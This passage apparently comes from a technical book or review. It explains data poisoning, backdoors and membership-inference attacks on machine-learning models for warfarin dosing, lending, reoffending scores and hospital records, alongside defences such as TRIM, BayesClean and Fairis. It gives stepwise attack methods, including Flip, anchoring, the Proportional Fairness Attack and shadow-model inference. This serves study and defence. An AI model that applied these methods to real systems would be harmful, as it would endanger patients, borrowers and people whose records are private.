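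Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger of the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC then showed, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), that an attacker doesn't need to query the model or know which method was used to fit it. In their attack, called Flip, the attacker works out how far he could move each dose in his substitute records within the plausible range. He keeps the records whose doses can move furthest and changes each dose to the far end of the range, leaving the features untouched. Most warfarin patients take fairly low doses, so the poisoned records are probably mainly those of unusually sensitive patients, now showing the highest plausible dose.

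Müller and colleagues set the poisoning rate at 2% because one dishonest contributor could supply about that much of the data. They count 59 contributors to the consortium's data, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. They suggest motives for such an attacker that range from personal grievance to a bet that a company's shares will fall. Across seven kinds of model, the poisoning raised the median error from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. It also reduced the number of patients with an acceptable dose, which they define as one within 20% of the patient's true dose, by about 21%.

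This result is more worrying than the changes of 139%, although the damage is much smaller. One clinic could supply all the false records, and a hospital could easily mistake a 30% rise in error for a difference between its own patients and the consortium's.

Flip also works against a neural network, where StatP does not. The network's error hardly changed (0.051 to 0.055) when StatP supplied 10% of the data, because StatP's records have extreme features that few real patients share. A flexible model can fit those records and still predict real patients well. Flip's records have realistic features, so they directly contradict the real patients' data.

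### Removing the outliers

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which relies on false records fitting the model worse than honest ones. The defender first estimates the number of honest records, n. TRIM fits the model to n records picked at random, calculates every record's error under that model, and refits the model to the n records with the smallest errors. It repeats the error calculation and refitting until the result stops changing.

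In the example with one false carrier, the defender knows that eight of the nine records are honest. For simplicity, TRIM starts here from a fit to all nine, which predicts 52 mg for carriers. The four honest carriers are each 12 mg from the prediction, the false record is 48 mg from it, and the non-carriers fit exactly. TRIM drops the false record and refits, and the predicted dose for carriers returns to 40 mg. The eight remaining records now fit exactly and the false one is 60 mg from the prediction, so TRIM selects the same eight in the next round and stops.

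Against the gradient attack, the TRIM defence kept the error of the LASSO and ridge models within 1% of the clean models' error on all three datasets. Older methods from statistics did much worse. Huber regression, which reduces the influence of records with large errors, made one house-price model 3.28 times worse than leaving it undefended. Against the Flip attack, however, Huber regression kept the error on the warfarin data to 8.46 mg, compared with 8.40 mg without poisoning. A good result against one attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against another.

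TRIM comes with a mathematical guarantee. If α is the ratio of false to honest records, and TRIM finds the best possible subset, then

error on (1 − α)·n of the honest records ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × L(D_tr, θ*)

where θ* is the weights of the clean model. For α = 20% the factor is 1.25. TRIM does not always find the best subset, though in the experiments the ratio was usually below 1.01. The more serious gap is that the guarantee covers only a share 1 − α of the honest patients, and the attacker can influence who is left out.

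In a hypothetical data set of 1,000 honest patients, 990 are non-carriers on 20 mg and ten are carriers on 40 mg. An attacker adds eleven false carriers on 100 mg, a poisoning rate of 1.1%. The model fitted to all the records gives carriers about 71 mg, which is 31 mg too high for the honest carriers and 29 mg too low for the false ones. TRIM, set to discard eleven records, therefore removes all ten honest carriers and one false one, and the carriers' dose becomes 100 mg. The guarantee still holds, because the model is exact for the 990 non-carriers. TRIM needs honest records to be the majority within each group whose dose depends on its own model weight, and in a group with a rare genotype, a few false records can outnumber the honest ones.

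The defender must also know how many records are false, which in practice he does not. If he assumes too few, some false records stay in the data. In the eight-patient example with two false carriers at 100 mg, a defender who expects only one recommends 52 mg. If he assumes too many, TRIM discards genuine patients' records, usually the least typical first.

Müller and colleagues dealt with this in an extended version, iTrim. It runs TRIM at a series of assumed poisoning rates, starting from zero, and records the error on the retained records each time. The error drops steeply while each step removes more false records, then levels off, and iTrim uses the first rate at which this happens. With 2% of Flip records in the warfarin data, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51 mg, against 8.49 mg on clean data, and the number of acceptable doses also recovered. However, Flip puts every false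 dose at an extreme, which makes the drop in error easy to see.

### False records that look honest

An attacker who expects a defence of this kind can choose less extreme records. Suppose the four honest carriers take 25, 35, 45 and 55 mg, still 40 mg on average, and the false record is a fifth carrier on 55 mg. Without any defence, the carriers' dose rises only to 43 mg. TRIM drops the record with the largest error, which is now the honest patient on 25 mg, who is 18 mg out, while the false record is only 12 mg out. The dose then rises to 47.5 mg, so the defence more than doubles the effect of the attack.

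In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in real data. They added a second goal to the outer problem, so that the attacker maximises the error while minimising the risk of detection, with an adjustable balance between the two. The risk measure keeps false records within roughly the normal scatter around the clean model's predictions. They tested the attacks against TRIM, Huber regression and a third defence, SEVER, on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. When the attacker put stealth first, most of the defences produced a worse model than no defence at all. However, each stealthy record does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them.

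In an artificial example, TRIM began to fail at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of false records. The false records had shifted the model so much that genuine records could have larger errors than false ones. The researchers' alternative, BayesClean, needs no estimate of how many records are false. It fits a model that gives a range of plausible doses around each prediction and rejects records outside that range, which widens when the records are less consistent with each other. BayesClean was about as good as its rivals at low poisoning rates and better than most of them above 20 to 30%. An older method that compares the training data with a small set of trusted records also did well on three of the four datasets. Verifying a few dozen patients' records by hand may be easier for a hospital than guessing how many of the rest are false.

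### Changing one patient's prediction

These attacks all try to make the model worse for patients in general. An attacker targeting one patient needs far fewer records, and the result depends heavily on the type of model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest version of a targeted attack on 30 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The attacker copies the victim's record exactly, gives the copy the wrong label and replaces another training record with it. The training sets had at most 2,400 records, so the one poisoned record made up about 0.04% of the largest.

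One copy reversed 98.7% of the previously correct predictions of a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. It reversed 52% for CatBoost, which also uses trees, and only 1.8% for logistic regression. Alparslan also tested two tabular foundation models, which their makers train in advance on artificial tables. For a new task, these models use the labelled records directly each time they make a prediction, with no further training. One copy reversed 53% of predictions in one model and 65% in the other, and three copies reversed almost all of them. Performance on everyone else's records barely changed.

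The linear warfarin model is probably closer to logistic regression in this respect, because all patients share its weights and one record moves each weight only slightly. A hospital that replaced it with a more flexible model to improve accuracy could lose that protection, although Alparslan did not test doses. The attacker needs write access to the data and knowledge of the victim's full record, which a member of the hospital's staff might have. A search for duplicates before each prediction would catch an exact copy. But if a foundation model reads live data, the attacker can delete the copy right after the prediction, and a later audit of the table would find only genuine records.

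An attacker also needs few records to plant a backdoor. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted ten altered records among 2,000 in a system that detects hostile network traffic. Between 96% and 99.7% of hostile records with the trigger then passed as harmless, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Relabelling 5% of the records without adding a trigger left accuracy at 99% or above. One of their triggers set several measurements ten standard deviations above the average. A simple range check would reject such values, and a dosing record containing them would look odd to a pharmacist.

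## Credit and reoffending scores: poisoning aimed at one group

The attacks on the warfarin model made doses worse for patients in general, so a hospital could detect them by checking the model's average error. An attacker who wants a lender to refuse one group of applicants can often succeed while barely changing the average error. Researchers have published such attacks since 2020 and tested them mainly on records of borrowers and criminal defendants.

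### Measuring the gap between groups

An invented lender has 10,000 applicants, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. It approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, which makes 4,900 loans and an overall approval rate of 49.0%. An attacker poisons the training data, and the retrained model approves only 36% of group B. The lender makes 40 fewer loans, and its overall rate falls to 48.6%. A manager who watches only the overall rate would probably not find the drop suspicious.

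Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, and the usual measure of failure is the difference between the rates:

parity gap = |P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)|

For the invented lender the gap grows from 10 to 14 percentage points.

The four-fifths ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. It comes from a rule of thumb of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The attack lowers the lender's ratio from 40/50 = 0.80, which just passes, to 36/50 = 0.72.

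Equalised odds requires the model to approve the same share of each group's good borrowers and the same share of each group's future defaulters. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, applies only to good borrowers. Suppose 6,000 applicants in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The clean model approves 70% of good borrowers and 10% of future defaulters in both groups, which gives 4,200 + 300 loans in A and 350 + 50 in B. The lender satisfies equalised odds exactly but still has a parity gap of 10 points, because a smaller share of group B would repay.

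If all 40 lost loans would have gone to good borrowers, the share of B's good borrowers who are approved falls from 70% to 62%. The model's accuracy, the share of all applicants it classifies correctly, falls from 77.0% to 76.6%. A real lender could only estimate these figures, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### From the largest error to the largest gap

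Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, kept the nested optimisation of the warfarin attack and changed only the attacker's measure of success. Their attacker takes a set of genuine records and rewrites the labels, so that everyone in the disadvantaged group has the good outcome and everyone in the advantaged group has the bad one. He then searches for the false training records that make the model most wrong about this rewritten set. For the invented lender he maximises

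Σ over B of error(x, "repaid") + λ · Σ over A of error(x, "defaulted")

The sum of errors is largest when the model refuses everyone in B and approves everyone in A. The factor λ is the size of B divided by the size of A, here 1/9, so that both groups count equally. The attacker uses this sum instead of the four-fifths ratio because it changes smoothly, while the ratio changes only when somebody crosses the cut-off and so gives the search no slope to follow.

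They tested the attack on artificial data and on the COMPAS data set, which most of this research uses. COMPAS itself is a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. For the data set, journalists at ProPublica collected the records of more than 6,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and noted whether police rearrested each one within two years. Researchers train their own models on these records, so none of the experiments involves the commercial product.

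On COMPAS, the white-box attack and a black-box attack prepared on similar records both widened the gaps with a more modest loss of accuracy. Once false records passed about 20%, the black-box attack became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy sharply, which would reveal it. An ordinary attack meant only to increase error affected the gaps much less. False records prepared against logistic regression also worked well on support vector machines and naive Bayes (two other standard classifiers), but less well on decision trees and random forests.

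In the artificial data, the gap grew mostly because the model approved more people in the advantaged group who should have been refused. The invented lender would be more likely to notice this kind of attack. Bringing the ratio down to 0.72 without changing group B's approval rate would mean raising A's to nearly 56%, which would raise the lender's overall rate from 49% to 54%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would do better to target B, the smaller group.

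*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposes two further methods. One of them, the anchoring attack, needs no optimisation. The attacker picks a borrower from group B who repaid and adds false B records with the same features, labelled "defaulted". The attacker also picks a borrower from group A who defaulted and adds false A records with that borrower's features, labelled "repaid". This shifts the cut-off between approval and refusal around these points, so the model refuses similar B applicants and approves similar A applicants. The attacker can choose the two borrowers at random or pick those with the largest number of similar neighbours.

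The influence attack starts from one record of each kind, copies them until the quota is full, and moves them step by step to maximise

error + λ · covariance(group, distance from the cut-off)

The covariance is large when A's applicants are well on the approval side of the cut-off and B's are well on the other side. A larger λ makes the attack focus more on widening the gap and less on reducing accuracy. Both attacks move any false record that an anomaly detector would reject to the nearest point the detector accepts, so a simple outlier filter will not remove it.

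On COMPAS, the German credit data (1,000 loan applicants) and a survey of drug use, the influence attack widened the gaps between men and women the most. The anchoring attack was subtler and faster, and in most cases it beat the objective of Solans and colleagues, although Mehrabi and colleagues rebuilt that objective inside their own attack instead of running the original. They also suggest that an attacker may want a government agency's model to look unfair so that people stop trusting it.

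### The Proportional Fairness Attack

Gradient methods need a model whose predictions change smoothly, which rules out the decision trees that many lenders use. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, November 2025) describes an attack without this restriction. It starts from the most unfair model possible, one that approves everybody in group A and refuses everybody in group B, whatever else their files contain. This model's parity gap and equalised-odds gap are both 1, the maximum.

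They prove that enough false records will force a naive Bayes classifier into this behaviour. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds that a group repays by one factor for each other feature. Suppose the invented lender uses this method, includes group membership as a feature, and trains on 10,000 records with the same make-up as its applicants. Group B then has 500 repaid loans and 500 defaults, so a B applicant starts at even odds. If an attacker adds 500 false B defaults, a poisoning rate of 4.8%, the odds become 500 to 1,000. To reach even odds, a B applicant now needs other features that favour repayment by two to one, where neutral ones used to be enough. As the attacker adds more false records, group B's odds approach zero. If the attacker also keeps the two labels equally common and gives the false records random features, the other factors all approach 1 and no longer affect the decision.

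Random features waste records, however, so the practical version uses a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains himself:

1. Train the surrogate on the real data plus the false records made so far.
2. Estimate which group's records would now widen the gap more, using the difference between each group's numbers of good and bad labels.
3. From that group, take real people whom the surrogate treats against the plan, meaning B applicants it would approve or A applicants it would refuse.
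4. Copy their records with the label that fits the plan ("defaulted" for B, "repaid" for A) and add them. If there is nobody left to copy, invent records at random.
5. Go back to the first step until the quota is full.

The second step lets the mix of A and B records vary as the attack proceeds, hence the name. The attacker repeats the whole procedure to get 100 candidate sets, tries each on held-out data and keeps the one with the best score:

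score = change in gap + 0.5 × change in accuracy + 0.5 × change in accuracy if it fell

Each change is a fraction of the clean model's value, and the gap is the average of the parity and equalised-odds gaps. The accuracy terms are meant to keep the attack from being noticed, because an owner may not deploy a model that performs worse than the last one.

The terms are too weak for that purpose, as the invented lender shows. Its gaps before poisoning, 0.10 and 0, average 0.05. The attack that cuts group B to 36% raises the average by 120%, to 0.11, and lowers accuracy by 0.5%, so it scores about 1.2. Another candidate might ruin the model, cutting accuracy from 77% to 50% and raising the average gap to 0.50. It would score 9 − 0.35 = 8.65, so the attacker would choose it. Higher weights on accuracy lead the attacker to choose less noticeable attacks, as Chan and Tong confirm.

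Their results show the same imbalance. The table compares the changes on COMPAS, in percentage points, with those from the anchoring attack when the attacker picks its most unfair candidate.

| Model | Proportional: accuracy | Proportional: equalised-odds gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −28.1 | +77.0 | −13.4 | +66.5 |
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 | +77.5 | −6.5 | +37.3 |
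| Decision tree | −30.6 | +77.5 | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.4 | +15.9 | −5.5 | +5.3 |

The attack works on decision trees, where anchoring fails. But the attacker added one false record for every real one, so the poisoning rate was 50%, far above the 20% that researchers usually take as the limit. Even a naive Bayes model that started with perfect accuracy would fall to 58%, and a model could score 55% on the COMPAS records by always guessing the favourable outcome. These figures do not fit Chan and Tong's description of the attack as stealthy. In their smaller attacks, their method usually still widened the gaps more than its rivals did, sometimes with a greater loss of accuracy.

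Two details limit how far the experiments apply to lending. The models take sex as an input, but US credit law generally forbids lenders to score applicants on it, so a real attacker would have to use features correlated with group membership, such as address or occupation. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good credit risks, but the outcome Chan and Tong treat as favourable covers only 30% of the records, so it is probably "bad credit". If so, the group they call advantaged in that data has the worse credit record, and the gap is the same size but harms the other group.

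### Models trained to be fair

To make its model fairer, a lender might train it under a constraint, such as an equalised-odds gap of at most 0.01 on the training data. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) that such a constraint can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning.

Suppose an attacker poisons 2.4% of the invented lender's training data by adding 250 records of group B borrowers who repaid despite very weak files. An ordinary model gets these records wrong but otherwise changes little, because they are few. A lender that must meet equalised odds cannot ignore them, because the model now seems to approve only 350 of 750 good borrowers in group B, or 47%, against 70% in group A. The lender could equalise the rates by approving only 47% of good borrowers in group A as well, which would turn away 1,400 people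 who would have repaid. It could instead approve the weak files in group B, but it would then also approve the many real defaulters who resemble them.

Chang and colleagues describe two such attacks. In the milder one, adversarial sampling, the attacker only chooses which genuine, correctly labelled records enter the training set, as an employee might who files some applications and discards others. In the stronger one, the attacker can also flip labels. The table shows the equalised-odds gap between Black and white defendants on COMPAS test data, at a poisoning rate of 9%.

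| Training data | No constraint | Gap limit 0.1 | Gap limit 0.01 | Exact equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random extra records | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Chosen genuine records | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Chosen records, some labels flipped | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

After the attack, the models with the strictest fairness constraints were the least fair on new defendants, although they met the constraint on their training data. Most of the records the attack chose came from the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. The unconstrained models got nearly all of these records wrong, while the constrained models changed to fit some of them. The constrained models lost accuracy mainly on white defendants, who were the majority. The comparison slightly favours Chang and colleagues' case, because the attack on the unconstrained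 models aimed only at accuracy.

The result depends on which measure the constraint uses. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, let the attacker set the balance between damage to accuracy and damage to fairness, and tested both kinds of constraint on COMPAS at the same 9% rate. When the attacker selected genuine records purely to widen the gap, tightening the equalised-odds limit from 0.12 to 0.05 raised the gap on test data from 0.13 to 0.19. Under demographic parity, the same tightening lowered the gap from 0.20 to 0.10, close to the clean model's gap. An attacker who changed one yes-or-no feature in each record did better under equalised odds, producing a gap of 0.21, against 0.08 for the clean model, while lowering accuracy by only 5 points.

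Both teams made the task easier than it is in court. Models trained on the full COMPAS records barely beat always guessing the same outcome, so the teams removed the hardest cases from the clean and test data and let the attacker build the poison from them. As a result, Van and colleagues' clean models were up to 95% accurate. An ordinary COMPAS model has less accuracy to lose, and its owner would have more trouble telling poisoning from poor performance.

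In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) study an attacker who can rewrite a random share of the training records. They prove that for some problems no training method, with any amount of data, can guarantee a model that is close to the best in both accuracy and fairness. They also prove that the unavoidable unfairness grows as the smaller group gets rarer. The attacker can even force a model that is as accurate as possible and still heavily biased.

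How much the size of the group matters is clear from a formula in Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. If a group makes up a share r of the data and the attacker controls a share α, he can shift the approval rate that a fixed model appears to have in that group by at most

α / ((1 − α)·r + α)

With 1% of the invented lender's records, the limit is 1.1 points for group A and 9.2 points for group B.

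Blum and colleagues reply that the impossibility holds only for models that always give the same answer to the same applicant. They let the lender ignore the model for a small random share of applicants and decide those by a weighted coin toss. Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then proportional to α, as it is without any fairness constraint. For example, correcting a false shift of 9.2 points in group B, which makes up 10% of applicants, means deciding about 9% of that group at random, or fewer than 1% of all applicants. Under equal opportunity, the loss can grow with the square root of α, so if 1% of records are false, accuracy could fall by something like 10%. Under equalised odds, a small α still causes a large loss in some natural cases, whatever the lender does.

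A 2025 workshop paper, *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, similarly concludes that the accuracy of the best possible fair model can collapse under malicious noise unless the model may randomise its decisions. A bank would find randomised decisions hard to put into practice. Two identical applicants could get different answers, and the bank would have to give the refused one a specific reason even though chance had decided the outcome.

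### A defence for lenders who train together

Most of these studies tested only attacks. Chan and Tong leave defences and fairness-trained models to future work, and Mehrabi and colleagues raise the question of whether existing defences would help but don't test any. *Fairis*, by Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), is an exception. It covers lenders that build a shared model without exchanging records. Each lender trains the model on its own borrowers and sends its updates to a server, which averages them. A dishonest lender can train its copy to favour one group and send those updates, corrupting the shared model without adding any false records.

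The usual method weights each lender by its number of records, however biased its copy is. Fairis uses the gap in equal opportunity that each lender measures on its own copy:

weight of lender k = (η − gap_k) / Σ (η − gap_j)

Here η is set slightly above 1 to keep every weight positive. With η = 1.01 and three lenders whose gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are 44%, 44% and 11%. The server also caps the size of each lender's changes, because a dishonest lender could otherwise make up for a small weight with a huge change.

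On Taiwanese credit-card data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight from 21% to 5%. The benefit to borrowers was much smaller. On the German data, the honest lenders' average gap was 0.364 with Fairis and 0.390 with the usual method. On the Taiwanese data, it was between 0.41 and 0.54 with every method. On US income data, the honest participants were already so unfair that the attacker did not stand out, and the defence gave them no advantage.

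The defence also relies on each lender reporting its gap truthfully. If the third lender in the example reported a gap of zero, its weight would be 38%, more than either honest lender's 31%. Trivedi and colleagues say that they do not solve this problem, and that solving it would require a way to verify the calculation. They also note that they did not compare their defence with FairTrade, an earlier method that had contained a similar attack much better than the standard fairness-aware method did. None of the experiments in this section used hiring or insurance records, so it is unclear how far the results apply to those decisions.

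### Attack or historical bias

An auditor who finds that the invented lender approves 36% of group B and 50% of group A cannot tell from those rates alone what caused the gap. Chang and colleagues warn that attackers could use their methods stealthily in existing systems because the result resembles historical discrimination or selection bias. Konstantinov and Lampert add that the bias "might go unnoticed for a long time", particularly where the system has no access to group membership.

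A sudden change is some evidence of an attack, since historical bias usually builds up slowly. But if the lender compared two batches of 1,000 B applicants under an unchanged model, chance alone would produce a difference of 4 percentage points or more about one time in fifteen. Running the old and new models on the same applicants removes this noise and would show which 40 people had lost their loans, but not whether false records or a bad year for group B had caused the loss.

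Checking the training records is more informative, though how much it reveals depends on the attack. Comparing the records with the bank's own ledger exposes false defaults. Anchoring and the Proportional Fairness Attack also leave pairs of records with identical features and opposite labels. These pairs would stand out in the German data, which has 58 columns after processing, but not in COMPAS, where Chan and Tong used eight features and many genuine defendants share the same values.

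Like historical bias, adversarial sampling leaves no false records. An auditor would need to compare the training set with the full pool of applications it was drawn from to see whether the selection was skewed. Even then, she might be unable to tell malice from careless collection, though the remedy for either would be to draw the sample again.

The audit can also go wrong if its data come from the same source. Suppose the auditor tests the poisoned lender on 10,000 records, and the attacker has replaced 100 randomly chosen records with B applicants whom the model approves. Group B's approval rate then appears to be about 42% and the ratio 0.84, so the lender passes the four-fifths test. An attacker who wants to discredit the lender can do the reverse and make a fair model fail.

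## Hospital records: finding out whose data trained a model

An attacker can learn about the people in a model's training records by studying the model's answers, without changing the model as someone poisoning a lender's records would. The simplest attack of this kind on a hospital's model is membership inference.

### Why taking part can reveal an illness

Suppose a clinic trains a model to choose drug doses for people with HIV and lets doctors elsewhere query it. Everyone in the training data has HIV, so an employer who learns that an applicant's record was included learns that she has HIV, even if the records don't list the diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about any model built around one disease. Yeom and colleagues add that in studies comparing patients with healthy volunteers, telling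 the two groups apart could reveal who is prone to a condition. In a general hospital's data, membership reveals much less, perhaps only that someone was once a patient there.

The problem is older than machine-learning services. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile can tell from a mixed DNA pool's summary statistics whether the pool includes that person's DNA. Membership inference similarly requires the attacker to already have the person's record, or most of it, as an insurer might.

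### Shadow models

A model's extra confidence about its training records is hard to recognise, because an attacker who sees a confidence of 80% cannot tell whether that is high for the kind of record he submitted. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, imitations of the target model whose training records the attacker knows because he chose them. The attack has five steps:

1. Gather records similar to the target's training data.
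2. Train several shadow models on known parts of them, with the same method or commercial service as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of others, and mark the answers "in" or "out".
4. Train another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" answers from "out" answers.
5. Submit the person's record to the real model and pass the answer to the attack model.

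An attacker without similar records can make them up using published figures for how often each value occurs. The attacker can also start with a random record and keep changing it until the target model classifies it with high confidence.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on 67,330 hospital stays that the state of Texas had released for research. The records covered injuries, diagnoses and general details such as age and length of stay, and the model predicted which of 100 common procedures the patient had undergone. The researchers trained it on 10,000 stays with a Google service and built ten shadow models. The model was right for 66% of the stays in its training data and 51% of others, a clear sign of overfitting. The researchers ran the attack on equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. About 66% of the records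 the attack identified as training data had been used in training. For more than 20 of the procedures, this figure was above 85%.

They also trained their own neural network on the Texas data and tried to protect it from the attack. The attack classified 83% of records correctly with no defence, and 73% when the network returned only the name of the procedure, without probabilities. Regularisation, the penalty on large weights described for the warfarin model, worked better. A moderate penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 66% and raised the network's own accuracy from 55% to 56%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 52%, almost chance, but also reduced the network's accuracy to 35%.

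The attack failed on a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. That model was barely overfitted, and a yes-or-no model gives an attacker only one number to study. Many credit and bail models are of this kind, so the Texas figures probably overstate the risk to the people whose data trained those models.

### Counting false alarms

Outside the laboratory, most people whose records an attacker might hold are not in the training data. The undefended Texas network shows why this matters. The attack found 95% of members, and 77% of the records it named were members, which implies that it also wrongly named about 28% of non-members. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are members, it names 95 of them and about 255 other people, so only 27% of the names are right. The general formula is

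precision = m·TPR / (m·TPR + (1 − m)·FPR)

Here m is the share of candidates who are members, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of members the attacker finds, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that average accuracy is the wrong measure of privacy. They describe one attack that is certain about one person in a thousand and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that has the same 50.05% chance of being right about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone. They recommend reporting how many members an attack finds while wrongly naming at most one non-member in a thousand. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025)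 describes this as the current standard.

The LiRA attack calibrates its test separately for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the person's record and half without. He converts each model's confidence p in the record's true label into log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. He fits one curve to the values from the models trained with the record and another to the values from those trained without it, then checks which curve better matches the real model's value.

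Suppose shadow models typically have 90% confidence in their prediction for a patient with an unusual history if they were trained on her record, and 20% if they were not. On the converted scale, these are 2.20 and −1.39. The real model's confidence is 85%, or 1.73. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, that result is about 117 times as likely if her record was in the training data. For a patient with a very common history, every shadow model has 95% confidence, so 95% from the real model doesn't help determine whether his record was used. An attack that picks the most confident answers would still rank him as more likely than her to be in the training data.

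At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that simpler attack found 0.1% of members in the Texas data, no better than chance, while LiRA found 33.2%. Among 1,000 candidates with 100 members, LiRA would flag about 33 members and one non-member, a precision of 97%. With only ten members among the 1,000, precision falls to 77%. Carlini and colleagues put the Texas result in an appendix because they consider the data too simple to support general lessons. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's error on new records to its error on training records, which a hospital can calculate without running an attack.

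### A model that continues patient histories

Newer hospital models can generate a patient's likely future record instead of a single label. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tests one such model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records. Each history becomes a sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory results, with markers for the time between them. Given the start of a sequence, the model generates a continuation. The paper introduces six tests, four that measure what an outsider can extract from the model and two that help to judge whether the extracted information endangers a patient.

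The trajectory test compares generated histories with real ones. For 3,000 training patients, the researchers gave the model nothing, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, and had it generate 100 more codes. The generated histories matched the real ones more closely when the model was given more codes. But the closest matches were short histories made up of common codes, mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, which would not embarrass patients if disclosed.

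The sensitivity test looks for diagnoses that carry a stigma, such as HIV, alcohol dependence or schizophrenia. The researchers removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. They also calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and 0.74 means that the patient with the diagnosis scores higher in 74 of 100 such pairs. The table shows the AUROC, followed by the number of correct flags out of all flags.

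| Known about the patient | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55; no flags | 0.62; no flags | 0.60; no flags |
| First 10 codes | 0.67; 6 of 17 | 0.71; 49 of 105 | 0.67; 8 of 9 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70; 8 of 18 | 0.72; 41 of 69 | 0.68; 11 of 15 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74; 23 of 56 | 0.75; 162 of 281 | 0.72; 202 of 280 |

(Tonekaboni and colleagues label the first number in each pair as the count of positive predictions, but it matches their precision figures only if it counts the correct ones.)

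The test can use any demographic facts a model accepts, such as age and sex, but EHRMamba2 accepts only age. With age alone, the test did little better than chance on infectious disease and somewhat better on the other two conditions. With 50 codes, 72% of its mental-illness flags were right, although 6% of patients had such a diagnosis. But it flagged only 11% of the patients with a mental illness and 2% of those with an infectious disease.

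The probing test examines embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to summarise a patient's history for other software. A classifier trained to read sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings scored between 0.50 and 0.57. For the membership test, the researchers scored 10,000 patients from inside and outside the training data by the probability the model gave to the least expected codes in their records. Members scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test used no shadow models and did not measure success at a low false-positive rate, so it is weak evidence about the few patients who may be most exposed.

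### Inference or memory

A model can reveal a patient's diagnosis because it memorised that patient's record or because it generalised from a pattern common to many patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two flagged patients. One had a very low count of CD8 immune cells, and the model generated an HIV diagnosis in over 30% of continuations. Low CD8 counts are common in people with HIV, so the researchers treat this as sound medical inference. The other was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department and soon went home. The model generated a diagnosis of alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, and the researchers found nothing in the prompt to justify it.

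The second example is less clear than they suggest. Heavy drinking is a familiar cause of falls, and a doctor might well ask a 48-year-old about it. The score was also barely above the threshold.

To settle such cases, the researchers used a perturbation test, in which they changed a flagged patient's age and left the other codes alone. If the diagnosis disappears after a small change, the model was probably recognising one person. In an artificial model built to memorise, changing one digit of the input cut the planted answer from 100% of outputs to about 2%. In the two real cases they discuss in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, and for alcohol abuse they fell among older people. Both results suggest that the model had learned a general pattern. But the researchers varied only age, so a model that recognised a patient by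 an unusual sequence of codes would still pass the test.

They did not report how often the sensitivity test flags patients whose records were not in the training data, which is the most direct way to separate the two explanations. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using models they had trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They took 300 training patients and 300 others, all with a diagnosis of depression, and prompted the model with the shortest opening of each history that no other training patient shared. At the model's best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. The rate was 11% to 12% for patients who had never had the diagnosis, so the model had learned something about who becomes depressed, but this test detected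 nothing specific to its training patients. The prompts were deliberately short, and in about a third of records depression first appears beyond the 1,000 codes the model could generate.

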